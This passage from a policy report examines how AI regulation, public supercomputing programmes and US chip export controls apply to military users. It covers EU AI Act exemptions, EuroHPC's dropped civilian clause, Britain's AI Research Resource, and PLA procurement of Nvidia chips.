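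Even without the exclusion, the compute rules would probably not apply to the ministry. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, anyone who modifies a model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For this model, a third is 2.1×10^24 FLOP. The ministry used 4.2×10^20 FLOP, which is 5,000 times less.

A problem arises if the ministry lends the model to the border police, who would be using it for a civilian purpose. The Act classes some uses of AI in border control as high-risk and imposes duties on data quality, records and human supervision. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed those duties, but once they apply, the police would have to account for training data that few of them are cleared to see. Experts quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for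 Military AI Entering Civilian Life* think this kind of transfer is a real risk, partly because some European companies supply both armies and police forces.

The legal position of private firms that do security work is also uncertain. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU law applies when governments require telecoms companies to keep or hand over customers' data, even for national security. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts security work whoever carries it out. Verfassungsblog suggests that a future ruling might bring the Act's scope into line with that case law. For now, a company that fine-tunes a model for an intelligence service is exempt from the AI Act but may still be subject to data protection law.

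### A model pretrained by a ministry

A ministry that pretrains its own model for military use has almost no duties under the AI Act, however much compute it uses. Article 2 exempts the development and testing of any model before its release, except for tests in real-world conditions. The military exclusion then covers the ministry's own use. The ministry would not have to notify the Commission of a training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. The same is true if a contractor trains the model, provided it stays with the ministry.

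There is less legal dispute here because nobody puts the model on the market. If the contractor kept a copy and sold it to civilian customers, the duties for general-purpose models would apply in full, and the compute used in the military training run would count towards the threshold.

### Exemptions outside the EU

California's law excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A company above the threshold that sells to the Department of Defense still has to publish its reports, but they need not cover how lawful military operations might use the model. If the department pretrained a model itself, California couldn't apply the law to it, because a state generally can't regulate the federal government's own work.

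In many other countries, developers have few duties that a military exemption could remove. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have influence over AI but no leading developer. Sixteen addressed at least three of the survey's four areas, which included risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. None outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated. In most of these countries, the rules that apply to a large model itself are much the same whether an army or a bank buys or builds it.

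### What binds armed forces instead

Most of the rules that do apply to military AI are internal. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations. The deputy defence secretary can waive this requirement when there is an urgent military need. The fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act requires the department to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

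The same act requires the department to write a standard method for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its "major" systems by January 2028. A system is major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but a model for 40 intelligence analysts doesn't, nor does one still in development, even if its pretraining took 10^26 FLOP. Basumallik and colleagues object that the most powerful systems may have very few users. Another provision creates a committee of senior officials to prepare for much more capable AI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 but has no staff or budget of its own.

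Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to decide whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a member but carries out similar reviews under its own policy. A review considers what the weapon does. Data centres and AI office assistants are not weapons and get no review, but it is disputed whether a model that only suggests targets needs one.

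Legislatures control funding and can demand reports, as Congress has done with autonomous weapons every year since 2024. Auditors and inspectors can examine a programme afterwards. The US defence department has an inspector general to do this, but Trump dismissed the incumbent in January 2025, which may discourage a successor from acting independently.

These US checks depend on how autonomous a weapon is, how many people use a system, how risky the use is or how much it costs, not on training compute. The closest things to a compute count are the roadmap in section 1532 and the map that the British Defence Committee recommended. Both are meant to show whether the armed forces have enough computing power, and neither sets an amount above which somebody must examine a model.

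### Do thresholds miss military AI?

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap*, the best-known criticism of this kind, that narrow compute thresholds "effectively exempt" the military use of commercial models. Almost no model had passed 10^26 operations when they wrote. Developers had built equally capable copies of large models with much less compute, and small models made for one military task often performed it better than large ones.

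Khlaaf and colleagues' deeper objection is that the debate over thresholds concentrated on whether AI might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, when armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and targeting. They blame Israeli systems such as Lavender for a large civilian death toll in Gaza. They note that these systems are not general-purpose models, but see commercial models moving into the same work. They argue that commercial models are useful for this work partly because of the personal data in their training sets, which no count of operations measures. They would restrict such data and may want military AI kept entirely separate from commercial models.

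Some of this is out of date, because the largest training runs of 2026 are well past 10^26 FLOP and belong to companies that supply classified networks. But the argument about small models still holds. Fine-tuning the model described earlier to find missile launchers took about 120,000 times less compute than the European threshold. A threshold low enough to cover that job would also cover a great many university projects.

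Defenders of thresholds can reply that missing a targeting program is not a fault, because nobody designed thresholds to catch one. The explanatory text of the EU AI Act says thresholds should be "strong predictors of generality", which is a property of a model and not of its use. *Training Compute Thresholds* likewise treats compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer study.

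The reply defends thresholds well, but not the law as a whole. In Europe, the military exclusion would keep an army's use of AI outside the Act even if the threshold were zero, so the gap that Khlaaf and colleagues describe comes mainly from a political decision about military power. Closing that gap would take rules on particular uses, such as who must check a suggested target and what data a surveillance model may contain. Counting FLOP could help with the narrower problem of a government training a very large model in secret, but the current thresholds don't apply there either.

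## Public supercomputers for civilian research

University researchers who need thousands of GPU-hours often apply to a public programme, which either owns supercomputers or pays cloud companies to supply the chips. Governments set up these programmes mainly for civilian research, but the European and British rules leave more room for military work than this purpose suggests.

### How public programmes share out computing time

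A public programme first limits who may apply, usually by country and type of organisation, and then chooses among the applicants. In peer review, independent experts judge whether a project is worthwhile and needs a machine as large as the one requested. A voucher scheme instead gives users credit for a number of computing hours, or pays part of the price, and lets them pick a supplier. Academics usually pay nothing, but most programmes expect them to publish their results.

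Peer review can be too slow for an army preparing for a crisis. EuroHPC is the body through which the EU and other European countries jointly buy supercomputers. It takes up to three weeks to decide on a small test, a month on an AI research project and six months on the largest projects, according to *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations. The largest projects have two application deadlines a year, so an applicant who missed the one on 4 May 2026 might not get an answer until April 2027.

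The duty to publish restricts military use too, even where no rule mentions armed forces. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on secret images could publish little of that work, but it could publish unclassified research, such as how to make a drone's vision model more reliable in fog.

### EuroHPC drops its civilian clause

EuroHPC's AI factories are supercomputers with support services for AI developers, and the largest has about 25,000 advanced chips. The planned "gigafactories" would each have more than 100,000 and cost €3 billion to €5 billion to build and run, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). If the chips matched H100s, 25,000 of them could train the 70-billion-parameter example in about a week, and a gigafactory could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

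When the European Union gave EuroHPC its current legal basis in 2021, Article 16 required that the use of its machines "shall focus on civilian applications". A defence ministry had little chance of getting computing time through the ordinary calls, but military use was not completely banned. The explanatory text allowed cybersecurity work with both civilian and military uses, and Article 17 let the EU demand direct access, without going through a call, for cases it considered essential to its security and defence.

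In July 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the civilian clause in its *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025). The proposal's memorandum gave the aim as allowing "civilian and security applications", though the new article contained neither "civilian" nor "security". The European Parliament, which had only an advisory role, left the deletion unchanged. The deletion became law on 20 January 2026 through the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026).

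Article 16 now opens the machines to public and private users, primarily for publicly funded research, public-sector applications and innovation by smaller companies. A defence ministry is a public body, so it can argue that its work is a public-sector application. This argument is fairly strong because legislators deliberately deleted the wording that counted against it. But the ministry is not entitled to computing time, and EuroHPC's governing board still sets the conditions of access.

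For gigafactories, the board may also write special rules for projects "related to security", a term the regulation doesn't define. The Commission's draft listed defence among the industries that need large amounts of computing, but the final text omits the list.

A second law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), is more direct. It changed several EU funding programmes to support rearmament, and its explanatory text states that gigafactories "should become key infrastructure" for expanding the use of AI in defence technologies. Courts and officials can use this statement to interpret the law, but it doesn't reserve any chips for armed forces.

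### Who can use a European machine

Public-sector users pay nothing for the EU's share of a EuroHPC machine. Under the 2021 rules, small companies working on their own innovations and larger ones taking part in EU-funded research also pay nothing. A large arms manufacturer developing a product would have to pay market prices. Commercial customers paying these prices could together use at most 20 per cent of the EU's share, which is at most half of a machine. On a machine with 25,000 chips, that is the equivalent of at most 2,500. The countries that host the machine control the rest of its time, and since January they have been freer to give some of it to their own armed forces.

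Defence start-ups have gained the most. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, still generally funds only civilian work, but the December 2025 law exempted the European Innovation Council's start-up funding from this rule. Companies whose technology has civilian and military uses can now apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*. Projects with Horizon Europe funding also qualify for free computing time on the EU's share of a gigafactory. A company that writes software for both rescue and military drones could therefore get EU funding and free computing time for the same project.

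A university with defence funding can apply like any other, but it has to follow open-science rules, so before starting it would need its funder's permission to publish.

Defence ministries could also get computing time at gigafactories without going through the science committees. The EU will pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match its contribution. The EU and the countries get computing time in proportion to what they pay. If each side paid 17 per cent of the equipment cost at a site with 100,000 chips, each would control the equivalent of 17,000, and the private consortium running the site would have the other 66,000. The regulation puts no civilian condition on the consortium's part, so a defence ministry could rent chips there like any other customer. It would still need its own country's accreditation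 before it put secret data on them.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion exempts armed forces from a set of duties, while EuroHPC's civilian clause mostly kept them from using its supercomputers. Removing that clause gives them access without adding any oversight of military use.

### Britain invites defence research

Britain's AI Research Resource consists of Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. Isambard-AI has 5,444 H100s, about 16 times the AI capacity of the US Department of Defense supercomputers counted earlier. If it ran nothing else, it could train the 70-billion-parameter example in 34 days.

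The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) named "AI for defence and national security" as one of four priorities for research on Isambard-AI. Applicants had a week to answer 17 questions, and an independent panel of AI researchers would choose among the applications. Only universities and public research organisations could apply, which ruled out defence companies but perhaps not the Ministry of Defence's own laboratory.

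The regular routes are open more widely. The Gateway route is for researchers in universities, industry and other British organisations. UKRI, the national funding agency, includes defence among the sectors it supports. An award gives 10,000 GPU-hours, to be used within three months. Small companies can get up to 20,000 GPU-hours through the Rapid Access route to develop AI products not yet on the market (UKRI, 2025).

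These awards are much too small for pretraining but large enough for fine-tuning. Ten thousand GPU-hours would run fewer than five chips for three months, and pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier would take 440 awards. Fine-tuning a model to recognise missile launchers, as in the earlier example, took about 60 GPU-hours, so one award would cover more than 160 such jobs.

However, the missile-launcher images were Secret, and the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI forbid any work above OFFICIAL. Users may process data marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE only if they add their own protections. The terms also bar commercial use and require users to share their results. A defence start-up could test an idea on the machine but couldn't run a finished product there for paying customers.

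The same terms prohibit "immoral purposes", such as violence. This ban is unlikely to cover defence projects that the government itself invited, though someone might cite it against weapons research. The other examples in the list concern crimes and abuse, such as fraud and drug trafficking.

The rules exclude military operations more clearly. The UK government's *AI Open Access call* describes another route, which covers four kinds of activity, from fundamental research to experimental development. The Gateway route covers the same four. Under these rules, a ministry could develop a better method of analysing images, but it couldn't use the chips to analyse live drone video during a war.

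### The United States and India

The US National AI Research Resource began in January 2024 as a pilot led by the National Science Foundation. It mainly allocates computing time contributed by government laboratories and cloud credits contributed by companies to researchers who apply, so it has no single stock of GPUs to compare with Isambard-AI. The pilot accepted researchers from universities, non-profit organisations and federal agencies, as well as small companies with federal grants. DARPA, the Department of Defense's research agency, was one of its partners.

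A military laboratory could therefore take part as a federal agency, at least for unclassified research, but a large defence contractor had no obvious way to join. In its AI Action Plan, the White House called for a permanent operating organisation and more computing power from private companies. It also proposed secure facilities at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, where researchers could use AI on restricted federal data, which covers much more than military secrets.

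India's government selects private cloud companies to provide chips through the IndiaAI Mission and pays part of the bill for approved users, who include start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies. In 2026 the mission offered about 38,000 GPUs at an average of about ₹65 an hour, or roughly 70 US cents. At that price, the 4.4 million chip-hours in the worked example would cost about $3 million, compared with $11.7 million at Spheron's rate. This slightly overstates India's price advantage, because the average includes chips that are slower than an H100.

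The mission's stated priorities are civilian ones, such as Indian languages, health care and farming. No well-known rule admits or bars military projects, so the officials who approve each application probably decide. A defence start-up would have a reasonable case for access, but the armed forces would have a weaker one for secret work, because the chips are in commercial data centres.

| Programme | Defence ministry | Defence company | University with defence funding |
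|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | Possible since 2026, and on the EU's request in special cases | Free for small firms' own innovation, market price for most others | Yes, if it can publish |
| UK AI Research Resource | Research only, up to OFFICIAL | Research and early development, with more hours for small firms | Yes, and a 2025 call invited it |
| US National AI Research Resource (pilot) | Unclassified research, as a federal agency | Small firms with a federal grant | Yes, for open research |
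| IndiaAI Mission | Unclear | Probably, for start-ups | Probably |

### The Genesis Mission and the nuclear laboratories

Civilian and military computing overlap most at the US Department of Energy. Its national laboratories run some of the world's fastest computers for open science, but three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, also design and maintain nuclear weapons. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the department is building a shared AI platform for research, the American Science and Security Platform. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War pledged to "support and leverage" this platform so that "warfighters and capability developers" would benefit.

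The strategy doesn't specify how many hours the armed forces would get, on which machines or at what level of secrecy. The laboratories already have several ways of separating users, and each would affect scientists differently.

The safest approach is to use separate machines for secret and unclassified work. Livermore's El Capitan, which has about 44,000 of the same AMD accelerators as the US Navy's Blueback, runs secret work for the nuclear weapons programme. Tuolumne, which has the same design but is about a tenth of the size, runs unclassified research. Scientists can test a program on Tuolumne and then move it to El Capitan, but the results need a security review before they can come back.

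A laboratory can also use the same machine for unclassified and secret work at different times. El Capitan ran unclassified science for its first few months, while engineers were still testing it, and then moved to a secret network. The move is hard to reverse because secret data may remain in the storage. A machine can switch repeatedly if staff remove or replace the disks, clear the memory and reconnect the network each time. If that took 12 hours, a machine that switched every week would lose about 7 per cent of its time.

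The department instead divides computing hours on machines that stay unclassified. Committees award most of the time on the largest of these to projects chosen by peer review, with some reserved for the department's own priorities. Military researchers could compete for those hours or receive part of the reserved share. Civilian scientists would lose little if the armed forces mainly used classified machines, but more if Genesis gave military projects priority on the unclassified ones.

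### Should civilian machines stay civilian?

The most measurable objection to military use is that it leaves less computing time for civilian researchers. If a defence ministry took 10 per cent of Isambard-AI for a year, it would use about 4.8 million GPU-hours, enough for 477 Gateway awards. The public would also learn less from the work if the ministry kept its results secret, because other researchers could not build on them.

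Military work could also complicate cooperation with foreign partners. EuroHPC gives time to researchers in associated countries outside the EU, but the December 2025 law allows one of its main funding programmes to restrict projects with military potential to organisations controlled from within the EU. A supercomputing centre with many such projects would have to screen more people and turn some of them away. Military work could damage trust within universities too. Dozens of German universities have "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research, although Bavaria banned such clauses in 2024. In wartime, a research centre that runs military software may become a lawful target.

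Civilian and military users have reason to share a gigafactory because few European countries could afford one for their armed forces alone, or keep it busy in peacetime. The European Parliament and Council of the EU also argue that cooperation between civilian and military researchers benefits both. This is plausible for skills, because few engineers can keep thousands of chips working together, and a defence ministry that trains its own staff on a shared machine doesn't have to hire such engineers away from a university.

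The argument that armed forces could use idle hours is weaker. A research machine with a long queue has few idle hours, so giving time to the armed forces takes it away from scientists. Gigafactories are more likely to have spare time, because nobody yet knows how much of it companies will buy. The European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) asked for regular reports on how fully each site was used, to avoid idle resources. The Council's final text requires data on the use of the EU's own time but not on the whole site, which will make it harder to tell whether military users are taking idle time or displacing other users.

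Secrecy limits what sharing public supercomputers with the armed forces can achieve. Unclassified, publishable defence projects fit most easily on these machines and do the least harm to open science, so supercomputing centres could reasonably let them compete on merit. The secret work that strains military computing most would still need accredited machines, so opening a university's supercomputer to the army would save a defence ministry much less than one would expect from the machine's number of chips. The EU's power to demand direct access for defence is riskier, because the 2021 law set no limit on the hours it could take. EuroHPC's board already monitors time by type of user, and it could cap this access and publish the total afterwards without revealing what the armed forces had computed.

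## Export controls against foreign armed forces

Supercomputing centres in Europe and Britain have begun to admit some military users. US export controls, by contrast, are the only large body of rules on computing power under which a buyer's link to an army is a reason to refuse a sale. They are aimed mainly at China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides on licences.

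### The chip, the country and the user

BIS applies three tests to an export. One measures the chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = S × b

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is S × b, where S is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity, and b is the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It does twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs an export licence for many destinations, and so do some slower chips that are unusually fast for their size.

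The country test covers both destination and ownership. BIS is strictest with Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes (Country Group D:5), which include China, Russia and Iran. It treats a company as belonging to one of these places if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there, even if the chips are going to the company's office in Germany.

The third test is military use. A "military end user" can be an army, a national police force, an intelligence agency, or a private company whose work supports a military end use, such as developing, operating or repairing weapons. A separate rule on military intelligence covers fewer users but many more goods, including ordinary office computers. Both rules apply only to a short list of countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence for some or all controlled technology.

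The first two tests already cover every Chinese buyer of the fastest chips, so the military test adds little there. It matters more for slower chips and for chips that BIS is willing to license to civilians.

### What a seller has to find out

1. The seller calculates the chip's TPP and finds the matching entry on the control list.
2. It establishes where the chip is going and who owns the buyer. If the buyer runs a data centre, the seller may also need to know who the buyer's customers are.
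3. It checks everyone involved against the Entity List and asks what the chip is for.
4. If any test requires a licence, the seller applies to BIS, which consults other departments, including the Department of Defense. BIS judges some applications case by case. Others face a presumption of denial, which means that it will normally refuse.

Many of these duties depend on what the seller knows. Under the rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a seller who deliberately avoids finding out can count as knowing. An honest seller can still be wrong about a buyer, especially when the chips change hands several times.

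### From the diffusion rule to licences for China

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips with few limits. Most other countries could have bought only roughly 50,000 H100s each until 2027 without special approval. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

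That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not formally withdraw it until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In between, BIS controlled model weights only during the brief dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Policy towards China loosened for a time. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Federal Register text (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The limits are just above the MI325X's specifications and well below those of Nvidia's newer B200.

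| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for a civilian buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must certify several things:

- The sale will not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them.
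- Exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of its US sales, measured in TPP.
- An independent American laboratory will test each shipment in the United States, using samples if it prefers.
- The chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user or purpose, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.
- No military user will get remote access to them, and the buyer has procedures for screening its own customers.

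The military condition also covers models trained on the chips. A buyer that runs a cloud service may not give military users remote access to these models. It also may not transfer their weights to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba, which has US approval to buy H200s, runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing any model it trained on licensed chips. If BIS does not enforce that reading, the PLA can download any such model that Alibaba publishes.

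Trade under the policy lasted less than a year. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers and charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through from Taiwan. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped but did not say why or for how long, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

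The Chinese government had already restricted imports to reduce its dependence on US technology, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting its permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 per chip. Either Nvidia sold most of the chips in other quarters or the count is too high. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips stored there have already passed the main US export check.

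### Renting a chip in another country

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could often rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology. When someone rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there, and only the customer's instructions and results cross the border. Lawyers in the export dispute over Anthropic's models cited official opinions that this kind of rental was not an export.

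In guidance from May 2025, BIS warned that a chip seller might need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. Americans who helped with such training could also need one. The guidance did not cover ordinary commercial training.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would close the gap by letting BIS regulate remote access in the same way as a shipment. On 13 November, *A New AI Dialogue, An Old Chip War* (Singh, 2026) still described restrictions on cloud access as proposals.

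The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its own rule three days later, and it took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) The rule's stated aim is to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments.

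The rule gets around the limits of export law by regulating the hardware. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

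The rule also applies after the sale. If a data centre in Brazil starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, that change of use needs a licence even though no chip has moved. Data centres that were already providing such services have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The requirement for existing services looks the most open to a legal challenge, because a company that continues a service exports nothing new. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about past deployments contestable.

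Armed forces could do a lot of AI work without reaching the threshold. With 760 H100s, a Chinese company could train the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example in about eight months. Fine-tuning that model to recognise missile launchers took 64 chips for less than an hour. Whether the new rule applies depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing it uses, so it mainly affects companies that train large commercial models. A military contractor that rents eight chips is far below the threshold, and only the older rules on military users and the conditions in H200 licences restrict it.

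### Allied armed forces

The British and French armies can buy H100s without a US licence, because the military end-user rules do not list their countries and the performance rule does not apply there. The same is true of the armed forces of most NATO members, Japan and India. Israel was exempt under the earlier rules that BIS restored in November. Computers designed specially for weapons fall under separate, stricter arms-export rules.

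A country with security ties to the United States may still need a licence to import these chips. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which host US forces, need one, as does Thailand, a US treaty ally. BIS extended the requirement to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil in November because it saw a high risk that chips sold there would end up elsewhere. In those five countries, sellers can supply companies headquartered in the United States without a licence if they report the sales. The Thai army would therefore need a licence to import its own H100s, but an American cloud company could install the same chips in Thailand without one and rent them to the army.

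Allies also depend on a policy that can change quickly. The diffusion rule would have capped chip imports by India, Israel and Poland, even though Poland is a member of NATO. A defence ministry therefore has reason to buy early or keep a second supplier, even if it needs no licence today.

### What Chinese procurement records show

The PLA and Chinese universities publish many of their invitations to bid and some of their contracts, and several groups have searched these records for American chips. The PLA's records show what it wants to buy, but seldom prove that anything arrived. University records are better evidence of purchases, though the universities' ties to the armed forces are looser.

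In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed the largest set of military records, comprising more than 3,800 military and government documents, and identified 374 companies in the supply network. Costello found that the controls had caused "friction and shortages" without ending military access. The analysis was for WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms and so has an interest in stricter checks. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, the records run from 2019 to 2025 and contain 540 requests for specific models, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 and A800. The United States first restricted the A100 by name in 2022, so the total includes requests from before and after the chip controls.

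McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, have read thousands of PLA procurement documents from the past three years. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), they reported hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware. In May 2025, one PLA laboratory wanted 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signals. A unit that wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer also required the supplier to offer V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick say that they cannot tell how much American hardware the PLA uses, and that many of the documents require Chinese technology.

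The quantities in these examples are small, but many of the US military's own purchases are also small. The US Air Force likewise bought sixteen H100s for the smaller of its two new research machines. A military laboratory can do useful work with very few chips, so it is hard to stop one from getting enough.

The university records confirm some purchases. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. If all 56 were H100s, training the 70-billion-parameter example model on them would take nine years, but they could be used to fine-tune it for many different tasks.

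In the Reuters article *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Baptista (2026) examined 26 records from 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001, paid $123,000 for two H200s in October. That is $61,500 per chip, which is more than the cost per H100 of Amazon's Indiana data centre, including the buildings. The difference suggests that buyers pay extra for scarce chips.

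Renting looks much easier. The university's cybersecurity school also signed two seven-month contracts to rent servers with eight H200s each. If each contract covered one server full time, the price was about $1.50 per chip-hour, well below the $2.65 that Spheron charged for an H100 in November. The records don't give the servers' location, so it is unclear whether the new remote-access rule would have applied there. Either way, each contract was far too small to reach the rule's threshold.

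### Separating military from civilian buyers

Northwestern Polytechnical bought its two H200s for its management school. They may never be used for military work, although the university's other departments could presumably use them. Banning all sales to the university avoids the need to judge each department, but also blocks civilian research. If the rule instead depends on the purpose of each sale, it requires information that a seller in another country can rarely check.

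China's military suppliers are just as varied. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* studied 2,857 AI-related PLA contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties were still the top winners. But only 338 of the 1,560 winning organisations received more than one award, so an American seller could easily deal with a future winner that had no military record at the time of the sale.

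Models are even harder to control. McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA had requested systems built on published DeepSeek and Alibaba models for uses including translation, drone coordination and cyberattack training. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so the PLA can benefit from such chips without owning any. A control that stopped every military purchase but did not restrict Chinese technology companies would not prevent this.

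### The gap in computing power

Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer accelerators than Nvidia, and its accelerators use more power for the same work.

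Seven per cent of Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 105,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, and if the whole site could work on one job, these could train the 70-billion-parameter example in less than two days, complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 28 days, and complete one of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size in less than nine months. The gap therefore limits how many very large models Chinese companies can train and how many experiments they can run at once. It does little to limit a military that wants to adapt existing models, provided the PLA can get time on such a site. The comparison covers only two sites and leaves out the machines that China's armed forces own.

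If the reported 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong, the Chinese government's own import policy may be holding back nearly six times the computing power that Huawei, the country's largest domestic chip maker, has installed at its Inner Mongolia site.

### Arguments over the controls

Supporters mainly argue that controls slow China down. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls chip shortages the most significant threat to China's ambitions in AI. Another CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, concluded that looser controls would help the PLA develop and use AI for command, surveillance and targeting. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in November that the PLA was still seeking Nvidia chips because Chinese chips lagged behind them (AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite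 US curbs* (2026)).

There is good evidence that export controls delay commercial developers, who need the largest clusters, but the evidence is weaker for the PLA. If the PLA loses as much time to clearances and data labelling as US forces do, having fewer chips may not slow it much. Nobody has published a measurement of how long the controls have delayed it.

Governments can also trade controls for concessions. The United States agreed to H200 sales after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and it could in principle ask for something in return each time it relaxes a rule. But a government that trades a control away gives up the delay it was meant to cause. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s also suggests that it values them less than Washington expected. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* contrasts this transactional approach with strict enforcement and describes a mixture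 of the two as more likely than either.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that selling chips to China kept Chinese companies dependent on American technology and that controls encouraged them to switch to Huawei. He also said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and did not need them. Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars from these sales, and the procurement records show that the PLA is interested in the chips. His argument that controls encourage companies to switch is stronger. McFaul and Bresnick report that DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run more of their models on Chinese chips, and that another developer, Zhipu, reportedly trains on Huawei's.

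However, China has promoted its own chips both when US rules were tight and when they were loose, so more American sales might delay the change without preventing it. Huawei also has to close a large gap in quantity, though that gap matters less for small military jobs. If a Chinese chip were half as fast as an H100, a unit could fine-tune the launcher model in the same time by using 128 chips instead of 64.

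Lost sales hurt the United States because chip companies use their profits to develop the next generation of chips. At the rate of its last quarter of licensed shipments, Nvidia would give up nearly $10 billion in sales a year. The January rule tried to limit the military risk of these sales by capping their volume and banning military users. The ban relies heavily on Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, and BIS has few ways to check inside China.

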